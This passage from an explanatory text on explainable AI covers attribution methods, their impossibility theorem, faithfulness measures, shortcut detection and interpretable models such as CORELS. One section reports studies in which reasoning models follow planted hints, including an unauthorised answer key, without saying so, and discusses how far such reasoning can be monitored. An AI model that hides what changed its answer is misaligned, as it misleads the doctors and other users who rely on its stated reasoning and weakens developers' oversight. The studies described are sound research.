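where x is the case, x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 to 1 along the path. With a baseline of 0, the feature in the example gets 1, as it should. But somebody has to choose the baseline, and for images it is often a black picture. A black pixel is then equal to its baseline, so the factor (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) makes its attribution zero, even if the network responds to a dark spot on a scan.

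A map can also be correct but uninformative, like the husky and flute maps in Rudin's example. She says such near-identical maps are common because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and a picture has the same edges whatever the label. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem. A doctor who saw a single map centred on a tumour might take it as evidence that the network recognises tumours, although the map for "healthy" could be the same. The maps could be identical for every label even if the network were always wrong.

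One photograph cannot show how common this is, and other methods do sometimes produce different maps for different labels. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a picture that a network had labelled "electric guitar", with "acoustic guitar" and "Labrador" as its next choices, and LIME highlighted different patches for each label. Producing a map for the second most likely label takes little extra work, and users can compare it with the first to see whether the two differ.

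### The impossibility theorem

The two-drug patient might seem an unlucky exception. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that similar failures are possible for every case and every feature under fairly weak conditions. The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the baseline distribution.
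- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear. LIME and plain gradients are not, so the theorem does not apply to them.

The setting must also meet two conditions: the feature must be able to take a continuous range of values around the case, and some of the baseline distribution must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. For any behaviour inside the neighbourhood, the class of possible models must include every model that behaves this way there and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this requirement.

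Now suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions of the model near one applicant, for example "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", and can see only the attributions. Call the user's lowest probability of a correct answer, over all models that fit the first description, the specificity, and the lowest probability over all models that fit the second, the sensitivity. The theorem states that, however the user interprets the attributions,

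specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each. Always answering "falls" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Any such guess, made without looking at the model, reaches the limit, so the user cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing.

A model with income as its only feature shows why. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the model's output for this applicant minus the average output. Two models could both give her 0.5 and average 0.3 over all applicants, even if near her income one model's output rises with income and the other's falls. Their outputs for people with very different incomes can keep the averages equal. Income gets +0.2 in both models, so she cannot learn from the attribution whether a higher income would raise or lower her score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near a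 case and any attribution value, some model has that behaviour and gives the feature that value.

The theorem applies to three tasks. The simplest is telling whether the output is sensitive to small changes in a feature. Another is recourse, which here means only deciding whether a person should increase or decrease a feature. The last is finding spurious features, for example by checking whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the output. SHAP is not reliable for the first task, but the plain gradient, a simpler method, succeeds every time if the changes are small enough.

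Ruishan Liu and colleagues studied which eligibility rules for cancer trials could be dropped. They read Shapley values close to zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on the survival results, which is the kind of inference that the theorem undermines. A value near zero can also mean that large effects cancel out on average.

Specificity and sensitivity concern the worst possible model, so the theorem does not show that SHAP misleads users of any particular model. For example, a user who knows that a model is linear can work out its behaviour exactly from the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested ordinary networks, ten on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in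 almost all of these experiments, on both recourse and spurious features. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on images. The image result matters less in practice because each feature was a single pixel, and a doctor would ask about a whole region.

Their remedy is to define the task precisely and then query the model directly. If someone wants to know whether the output changes when a feature moves within some range, an analyst can run the model at many points in that range and look. For models whose output cannot change faster than a known rate L, they prove that n random queries never raise a false alarm and detect a real effect with probability

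1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where δ is the width of the range and ε is the smallest change in output that matters. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a probability of 92 per cent for one feature. The cost grows exponentially if features may act together: for a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for over 90 per cent.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

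A hospital may not know which questions to test with direct queries. Supporters of attribution methods often argue that an explanation will reveal an unexpected shortcut. To test this, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. However, the shortcut was easy to see and name, and almost half of the students had thought of it without help.

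Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a harder test with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class only. For example, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty might carry the tag. They counted a model as dependent on the signal if adding it to other images switched more than 85 per cent of them to that class. They also trained normal models for comparison, and with these, adding the signal switched less than 10 per cent of the images.

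The researchers then compared attribution maps with an ideal map that marked only the signal, using a similarity index on which identical images score 1 and unrelated images score almost 0. When they knew about the tag and gave images containing it to a model that depended on it, the maps were moderately to highly similar to the ideal in most tests. But the maps also highlighted the tag when the model did not depend on it. For dog photographs, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for the model that depended on the tag and 0.76 for the normal model, so a highlighted tag was not evidence of a shortcut. None of the methods reliably revealed dependence on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

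Adebayo and colleagues imitated an engineer who does not know about the signal by comparing maps from the two kinds of model on images without it. For three of the four attribution methods, the maps were only weakly similar, with scores between 0.32 and 0.42 in the tests with the tag. An engineer with only one model would miss this possible warning because they would have no other maps to compare. Even with both sets of maps, a difference between them does not show what is wrong.

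Their study with 200 people is better evidence on this point. Participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated dog-breed models from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Among those who had not been warned about possible spurious signals, the median rating for a model that relied on one was 4 without any explanation and 3 with an attribution map. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. The median was also 3 with two other kinds of explanation: one that measures how strongly a model responds to a concept chosen by the user, and one that lists the most influential training images. Even among participants who had been warned, only those given the concept method rejected the model, with a median rating of 2.

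Researchers still disagree about whether explanations can reveal an unknown shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure this and argues that some explanations may. It also notes that researchers have questioned explanation methods in adversarial settings, where somebody deliberately manipulates the explanation.

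## What makes an explanation faithful and how to test it

Adebayo and colleagues could recognise a misleading attribution map because they had planted the hospital tag themselves and knew which of their models depended on it. A hospital that buys a finished model doesn't know what the model depends on, so it can only compare the explanation with the model's behaviour. There are many ways to do this, and they often give conflicting results. People also easily mistake other qualities for faithfulness, such as sounding right to an expert or predicting the model's outputs.

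### Explanations that sound right

An explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to people who know the subject. A radiologist would probably accept an explanation that attributed Sybil's score to a ragged nodule and dismiss one that attributed it to the ECG electrodes, even though the electrodes did raise the score.

The same problem affects tests that compare a heat map with a radiologist's outline of a tumour. Oh and Jin (2026) point out in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a match supports an explanation only if we assume the model already tracks the disease. If the model relies on electrodes instead, a faithful map should highlight the electrodes and therefore fail the test.

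Oh and Jin also warn against treating a faithful explanation as a discovery about the world. Accuracy measures how well a model's predictions match what happened, and faithfulness measures how well an explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model's calculations reflect how the disease develops, so perfect scores on both would not show that a feature causes cancer. An explanation can suggest a cause, but researchers need experiments or independent evidence to test it.

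### Explanations that only imitate the outputs

According to Rudin, ProPublica's linear model may give race a role that it does not have in COMPAS itself. She adds that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear.

Suppose a secret score depends only on age. It is 10 at age 20, 4 at age 30 and 2 at age 40. In the records, everyone in group A is 20 or 40, and everyone in group B is 30. An analyst who fits a linear formula to age and group gets

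18 − 0.4 × age − 2 × (1 for group B, 0 for group A).

This formula matches the secret score exactly for everyone in the records. It also seems to show that being in group B lowers a person's score by two points, which is false. The formula uses a straight line for an age effect that bends, and the group term corrects the resulting error.

The analyst would discover the error if she could run the secret score on new cases. A 30-year-old in group A would get 6 from the formula and 4 from the score. Outsiders cannot run COMPAS on new cases.

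The example shows only that Rudin could be right. She suggests that this may be the main flaw criminologists found in ProPublica's analysis, but that analysis is disputed, and hers is one reading of it.

### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Someone who can run the model can test an explanation by changing the features and watching the output. Let s(x) be the model's score for the outcome being explained, such as the probability that a refused applicant x would default.

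Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure called infidelity in 2019. It applies to an attribution φ, and treats the attribution as a forecast of how the output will change:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²].

Here I is a random change that the analyst subtracts from the features. The forecast fall in the output is φ·I, the sum of each feature's attribution times the amount subtracted from that feature. The term in square brackets is the actual fall. Infidelity is zero when the forecast is perfect.

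DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures in 2020 for a rationale, a set R of features that someone names as the reason for an output:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept),

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed).

A good explanation has a low sufficiency value, meaning that the named features alone nearly reproduce the output, and a high comprehensiveness value, meaning that the output falls without them. DeYoung and colleagues worked with text, where an analyst can delete words, but in a loan application she has to replace a feature's value with an ordinary one.

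Suppose a model gives an ordinary applicant a 5 per cent chance of default. It adds 35 percentage points if an applicant has late payments, high debt or both, and 5 points for a recent move. An applicant with all three gets 45 per cent. One explanation names her late payments as the reason, and another names her move.

| Named reason | Output with only this feature kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Output with this feature replaced | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
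|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 40% | 5 | 45% | 0 |
| Recent move | 10% | 35 | 40% | 5 |

Her late payments are correctly rated the better explanation by sufficiency, because they would almost account for the output by themselves. They are also correctly rated the worse one by comprehensiveness, because her debt has the same effect, so removing the late payments changes nothing.

Infidelity can rank the same two attributions in opposite orders, depending on which changes the analyst tries. The Shapley values for this applicant are 17.5 for late payments, 17.5 for debt and 5 for the move. A second attribution gives these features 0, 0 and 5. If the analyst replaces one feature at a time, the output falls by 0, 0 and 5, so the second attribution has an infidelity of zero and the Shapley values have one of about 204. If she replaces all three features at once, the output falls by 40.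 The Shapley values add up to 40, so their infidelity is zero, while the second attribution adds up to only 5, an error of 35 points and an infidelity of 1,225.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) constructed a four-feature model and three explanations of the same output, each ranking first on a different one of the three measures. The explanation with zero infidelity ranked last on the other two. Adding a feature never lowers the model's output, so the measures can disagree even about a fairly well-behaved model.

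### The choices behind a measure

To find out where such disagreements come from, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing measures in a common form:

Faith(e) = A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν.

Here e is the explanation, and ν determines which altered cases ω the analyst compares with the original. The rule ℓ assesses the model's response in each comparison, and A combines the assessments into one number. The table shows these choices for four of the measures.

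| Measure | Altered cases | What counts in the explanation's favour | Way of combining results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the features | A small squared error in the forecast | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features, replaced by baseline values | Larger falls in output for groups with larger total attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The named features removed | A large fall in the output | Single comparison |
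| Sufficiency | All other features removed | Little or no fall in the output | Single comparison |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures track different quantities because an explanation can mean more than one thing. If so, researchers can't choose among the measures by precision alone. For example, "late payments" could mean that the refusal depended on late payments, or that late payments were enough for a refusal. Once someone has chosen a meaning, the model's outputs show whether the claim is true.

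On this view, the right measure depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a reason the output depends on, so comprehensiveness suits her better. Sufficiency suits a regulator who wants to know whether the stated reason alone could have led to the refusal. In the example, neither late payments nor debt alone scores well on comprehensiveness, but the two together score 35, so the applicant has to deal with both.

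The framework requires a bank to state and defend its choices, so it is harder for the bank to pick whichever measure makes its explanations look best. But the framework does not always determine what the bank should choose. When Shanklin and colleagues applied it to one bank's procedure for selecting the reasons in refusal notices, they found good grounds for using a particular standard of comparison but no decisive grounds for how to treat interactions.

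It also covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs. Two networks that give the same output for every input would get the same result on these tests, even if they worked differently inside. Removing features can also create inputs unlike any in the training data, so the output may fall only because the altered input is unusual. Some researchers therefore remove the features from the training data and retrain the model, but they are then testing a different model.

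### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer treat an explanation as a set of instructions for predicting the model's output. If the instructions are good, someone who has only the explanation should be able to reproduce the outputs for new cases. Their test works as follows:

1. Compute the explanation on training cases.
2. Turn it into one curve per feature, which gives the effect of each value of that feature.
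3. For each new case, read off the effect of every feature and add the effects to the average output.
4. Calculate R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that these sums reproduce.

Partial dependence already produces curves. For SHAP, Selbæk and Hammer sorted each feature's values into 20 bins and averaged the attributions in each bin. They did the same for LIME after converting its slopes into contributions. They avoided estimating new outputs from the summed SHAP values of similar training cases. Those totals depend only on the model's outputs, so invented values with the same totals would do equally well.

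The researchers also used nine synthetic datasets, and they split each of the 13 real ones into training and test cases in 20 random ways. On the real data, SHAP had an average R² of 0.80, partial dependence 0.70 and LIME 0.54. Accumulated local effects, a method similar to partial dependence that adds up changes in the output over narrow ranges of a feature, had 0.71. When the researchers shuffled the values along each curve, all four scores fell below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average output. This shows that the test responds to the content of an explanation.

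LIME's score rose to 0.76 when the researchers rescaled its curves, so its explanations were often too weak rather than wrong in shape. The researchers also left out a real dataset on which partial dependence had failed so badly for one model that the failure dominated the averages. Leaving it out makes partial dependence look better.

SHAP's lead over partial dependence depended on the data. On all five synthetic datasets, which had independent features, SHAP did slightly worse, by an average of 0.005, as Selbæk and Hammer's proof about summed curves predicts. On the real data, where features depend on one another, SHAP did better on 12 of the 13 datasets, by an average of 0.096. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that dependence between features determines which method does better. This is likely, though real datasets also differ from synthetic ones in other ways.

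The averaging in bins could itself have given SHAP an advantage, so the researchers put the model's own outputs through the same procedure, without any attributions. With rescaled curves, this gave an R² of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for SHAP and 0.81 for partial dependence. The attributions therefore add something, but much of the score can be reached without them.

A more serious limit is that the test measures how well an explanation imitates the model's outputs. The linear formula for the secret age score would get a perfect R² on cases like those in the records, even though it is wrong about group B. Selbæk and Hammer do not fit a new formula to the outputs, which makes this kind of error less likely but still possible. They also compared two versions of SHAP for tree ensembles that handle absent features differently, which can shift credit from one feature to another. The scores differed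 by only 0.0004. Both versions may have given similar attributions on these data, but a score for reproducing outputs cannot show which features a model uses.

### Measures that missed the damage

Researchers can also test the measures themselves by applying them to two explanations, one known to be worse. Selbæk and Hammer added increasing amounts of random noise to the curves from the real datasets and, separately, shuffled each curve's values. They then recorded how often six measures ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one, which would happen half the time by chance.

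| Measure | Mild noise | Heavy noise | Shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilding the outputs | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

Infidelity usually detected noise, but in about two-thirds of the tests it failed to rank the intact explanation above the shuffled one. A shuffled curve might assign the effect of a high income to a low income, so it is worthless as an explanation. Selbæk and Hammer point out that shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects, and they think infidelity mainly tests size. Their tests used small random changes to the features, and infidelity might do better with other changes.

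Sparseness and complexity both measure how much an attribution concentrates on a few features. Noise tends to inflate some feature's attribution by chance, which increases the concentration and improves both scores. Short explanations are easier to read, but a good score on either measure is not evidence that the explanation is true.

Max-sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, detected nearly all of the damage here. But an explanation that never changes would get a perfect score, whatever the model does. The rebuilding test did about as well as faithfulness correlation, an older measure, and the test's inventors do not claim that it is better. Their experiment damaged curves, and damaging individual attributions instead might reorder the measures near the top of the table.

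### Reasons that a language model writes

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. To test whether this text is faithful, researchers introduce a known influence on the answer. They ask a multiple-choice question without and then with a hint towards a wrong answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. They then count how often the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

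Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). They also rewarded models for using the hints during training. The models used them more, but mentioned them in less than 2 per cent of cases.

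Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 exam-style questions, many of them in science. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own earlier response, and a third to unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young also used a program to search for telltale words, and a panel of three language models judged the cases where it found none.

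| Model | Acknowledged the hint, according to word search and panel | According to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 98% | 90% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 85% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91% | 73% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80% | 57% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75% | 63% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 72% | 81% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67% | 61% |
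| QwQ-32B | 67% | 56% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37% | 40% |

A model's size had almost no relation to how often it acknowledged a hint, but the type of hint mattered a great deal. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, models acknowledged the unauthorised answer key in 79 per cent of cases, the professor's hint in 54 per cent and their own supposed earlier answer in 36 per cent. A hospital might worry most about the professor's hint, since doctors often tell a model what they suspect. The model could then repeat the doctor's guess and support it with medical arguments, without mentioning that the doctor had suggested it.

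The rates also depend heavily on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B is the most faithful of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion study of the same cases, reports overall rates of 69.7 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, 74.4 per cent with the word search alone and 82.6 per cent with the word search and the panel. Part of the gap arises because the word search counts any mention of the hint, even if the reasoning does not rely on it. No one labelled the cases by hand, so the studies cannot show which method is most accurate.

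Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is almost twice as high as Chen and colleagues'. Young says the likely reasons are more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. We can therefore infer little from either study's percentage about how the same model would behave in a clinic. But both studies show that these models often don't mention something that changed their answer.

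*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint giving a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider option C and find an argument for it. If that argument then determines the answer, the written reasoning describes it correctly but omits what prompted it. The hint test counts this as a failure. It would also count a model that switched to the hinted option for some other reason. Young asked each question without a hint only once, so the data cannot show how often that happened.

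Another kind of experiment changes the model's written reasoning instead of the question. Young describes how Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the model probably did not depend on it. The results varied widely between tasks, so a model that passes this test on mathematics could still fail it on diagnoses.

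Many users never see the full reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, though final answers may omit the hint simply because they are short. A doctor who reads only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

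A model's reasoning can help developers notice that it is doing something dangerous even if the reasoning is incomplete. Researchers call this monitorability. It requires less than faithfulness, because a developer who reads thousands of texts can catch a problem that only some of them reveal, whereas a patient needs the reasoning about her own case to be right. Monitorability can decline as developers release new models. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that it had decreased with GPT-6 Astra.

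## Whether interpretable models can replace black boxes

An interpretable model is its own explanation, so a hospital that uses one does not need to test whether a separate explanation is faithful to it. Rudin therefore considers a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. The rule would still allow a deep network that performs better on medical scans than any interpretable model. Its effect would depend on how often interpretable models match black boxes. Rudin says that in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box.

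### Rule lists, points scores and additive models

In a rule list, the first rule that fits a person determines the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, the program that produced the Florida rule list described earlier. It finds the best list for a set of records. Rudin is one of the authors. They used court records from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. In seven of ten runs, CORELS produced the following list, which differs from the earlier one only in its second age range, or a close variant:

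1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

CORELS minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

Here λ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point. The features gave about 122 possible conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20", which can form about 1.8 million lists of three rules and 211 million lists of four. CORELS avoids checking them all by building lists one rule at a time. Later rules cannot correct the mistakes of earlier ones, because they apply only to people no earlier rule fits. Suppose the best complete list so far has a total of 0.35. An unfinished list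 whose three rules already misclassify 34 per cent of people must total at least 0.34 + 0.015 = 0.355, so CORELS discards it and every list that begins the same way.

Rudin reports that CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. The result comes with a proof that no other rule list built from the same conditions has a lower total of training error and length penalty. The proof does not cover new cases or other kinds of model.

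A points score adds up a few whole numbers and converts the total into a risk. Doctors have long built such scores by hand. A program called RiskSLIM chooses whole-number points from −10 to 10 by minimising the error used in logistic regression plus a penalty for every feature that gets points. Rudin shows a RiskSLIM score that predicts arrest within three years of release from prison, using five items about age or earlier arrests. For example, a person gets one point for having at least two earlier arrests and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses one for being 40 or older.

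| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

These risks follow the formula 1/(1 + e^−(points − 1)), so each additional point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

An additive model has one curve per feature:

score = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ).

A generalized additive model has a curve for each feature. Unlike the weights in logistic regression, these curves can bend. In a model of heart disease, the age curve might stay flat until 50 and then rise steeply. A doctor reads each feature's contribution from its curve and adds the contributions together. The curves look like partial dependence curves, but those summarize a model, while these are the model itself.

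An additive model cannot represent interactions unless the developer adds terms for particular pairs of features. Without these terms, it would fail on the two-drug model as the partial dependence curves did, whereas a rule list could separate high-risk from low-risk patients with two rules and a default. Developers therefore have to choose a type of model that suits the data, and one interpretable model's failure does not show that all of them would fail.

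Selbæk and Hammer conclude that if the features are independent, explaining a black box with one curve per feature leaves out exactly as much as an additive model would. A hospital that uses these curves keeps the black box's extra accuracy, but its doctors cannot see from the curves where it comes from.

### COMPAS against three rules

Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with COMPAS on the records of 6,907 people. They divided the records into ten parts, fitted a rule list to nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and they counted 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge. The rule lists were right for 66.5 per cent of people on average and COMPAS for 66.0 per cent. The difference is about 35 people, and each method's accuracy varied by nearly two percentage points between tests, so the two did about equally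 well.

CORELS had an advantage because it learned from the same county's records, whereas experts designed COMPAS without fitting it to them. Reducing COMPAS's ten risk levels to yes or no may also have removed useful information. The comparison is weak evidence about complex models, since Rudin believes that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. Angelino and colleagues found that their rule lists matched methods such as random forests, which is more relevant evidence about them.

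Like COMPAS, the simple lists wrongly predicted new charges for black people more often than for white people. CORELS did not choose any rule about race, even when race was available as a feature. Angelino and colleagues point out that the black people in these records were younger on average and had more recorded crimes, 4.4 compared with 2.6 for white people. With a published list, people can at least see that age and criminal history produce the disparity, and argue about whether courts should use those factors.

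Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin counts more than 130 items behind COMPAS and supposes that a person enters each one wrongly 1 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73.

With an assumed error rate of 1 per cent per item, a rule list that needs only age, sex and the number of earlier offences has about a 3 per cent chance of using at least one wrong input. If only some of the 130 items affect the re-arrest score, fewer of those scores would be wrong. An error in one of three items is also more likely to change the prediction than an error in one of 130. Publishing a score does not prevent mistakes either. Angelino and colleagues mention that a fully public score with nine factors has been miscalculated in serious criminal trials.

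### The argument from many good models

Rudin has a general reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. It concerns the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. This is the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}.

F is the family of models under consideration, L is the average error, f* is the best model and ε is the extra error that someone is willing to accept. The argument has three steps:

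1. A finite set of records rarely singles out one model, so many different models come close to the lowest error.
2. If these models are numerous and varied enough, simple functions can probably approximate some of them well.
3. A simple function that closely approximates an accurate model is itself accurate, so the Rashomon set probably contains a simple model.

Rudin notes that very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data, which she offers as evidence that many models can be about equally accurate. She says only that a large set of such models, called a Rashomon set, "probably" contains interpretable ones, and this inference can fail in several ways.

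A large set of accurate models need not be varied. A developer could train an image network a thousand times from different starting values and get a thousand networks with different weights but almost the same outputs, none of them close to a short rule list. The set can also be too small to include a simple model. If a risk depended on an irregular pattern across 20 drugs, and a hospital had plenty of records for every combination, only models that reproduced the pattern would be accurate, and perhaps no short model could do so.

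A simple model may also be hard to find, even if one exists. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, finds that methods designed to produce very small models take significantly longer to train. Even a small ε can hide a serious loss. If accuracy falls by one percentage point, the model makes 100 more mistakes per 10,000 patients, and all 100 could be people with the same rare disease.

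Having many good models to choose from also makes individual predictions less certain. In three of the ten Broward County runs, CORELS produced a list with an extra rule, which predicted a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three earlier offences. A 24-year-old with two earlier offences is therefore high-risk on one list and low-risk on another, although CORELS fitted the lists to largely the same records. Rudin sees an advantage in having several good models, since experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. But the reason the 24-year-old receives then depends partly on which list the court happens to adopt. Black boxes can disagree in the same way, but the disagreement is harder to notice.

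### How much accuracy a simple model costs

Rudin's main practical example is a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. The data included free-text repair tickets, inspection reports and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. On any one version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Interpreting the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced, and correcting these improved performance significantly. The most accurate models were simple ones with meaningful features.

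This is a participant's account of one project, and no second team tried to find the same errors with a black box and post-hoc explanations. Post-hoc explanations can also reveal faults, as LIME did with the word "Posting". But the project shows why comparisons on fixed datasets can miss a benefit of interpretability. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes, and an additive model she helped build won a prize.

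Selbæk and Hammer's comparison covers a wider range of problems and does find a gap. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Their eight classification datasets include breast cancer, diabetes, heart disease, spam and wine quality. Four kinds of black box had an average AUC of 0.917, an additive model 0.900 and a linear model 0.883. They attribute the gap between the black boxes and the additive model to interactions between features, so adding terms for a few pairs of features to the additive model might close part of it. But the gap could be larger in practice, because 0.917 is an average over the four kinds of black box and a developer would choose the best one for each dataset.

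Given 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black boxes would rank the negative case higher in 83 pairs and the additive model in 100. The effect on patients depends on where the hospital sets its threshold. For example, a hospital might screen 10,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease, and set the threshold so that 10 per cent of the healthy people get false alarms. If the scores of sick and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.917 would find about 75 of the sick people, and one with an AUC of 0.900 would find about 70. With differently shaped curves, the gap at this threshold could be larger, or the additive model could do better.

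A model's AUC also depends on which people it is tested on. Rudin and colleagues mention a case from fertility medicine in which including many obvious cases inflated the AUC. If half of the healthy people in a test are so clearly healthy that any model ranks them below every sick person, a difference in AUC of 0.034 between two models on the difficult cases shrinks to 0.017 overall.

Averages can also hide datasets on which a particular simple model fails badly. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every class equal weight. Logistic regression came within 0.15 of XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on four of the paper's seven datasets, but did far worse on the other three, which the paper abbreviates as CO, GE and CA.

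| Model | CO | GE | CA |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (black box) | 0.942 | 0.638 | 0.974 |
| Logistic regression | 0.476 | 0.224 | 0.358 |
| Decision tree | 0.844 | 0.448 | 0.932 |
| XNNTab | 0.878 | 0.634 | 0.955 |

A decision tree recovered most of the loss on CO and CA, which again shows how much the choice of form matters. XNNTab, a neural network designed to turn its internal features into ones people can describe, came closer still on all three. The paper *XNNTab* classes every model in the table except XGBoost as fully interpretable, but following a neural network's learned features takes much more work than following a short list of rules.

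*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) applies the word "interpretable" to a model even further from one that people can calculate by hand. It modifies TabICL, a large network for data in tables, so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, and users can see the weights. On 55 datasets, the modified model was right 82.88 per cent of the time, within 0.2 per cent of the original. A bank could therefore tell an applicant which past borrowers counted most towards her score. However, the weights do not show why the network treats those borrowers as similar to her.

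### Images and free text

Rudin's claim about equal accuracy mainly concerns data in tables, where each feature means something by itself. For images, she proposes networks with interpretable parts. One network identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph, such as the head or throat, with parts of training photographs. It then adds up the weighted similarities for each species. These comparisons are steps in the calculation, so the explanation is not post hoc. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from.

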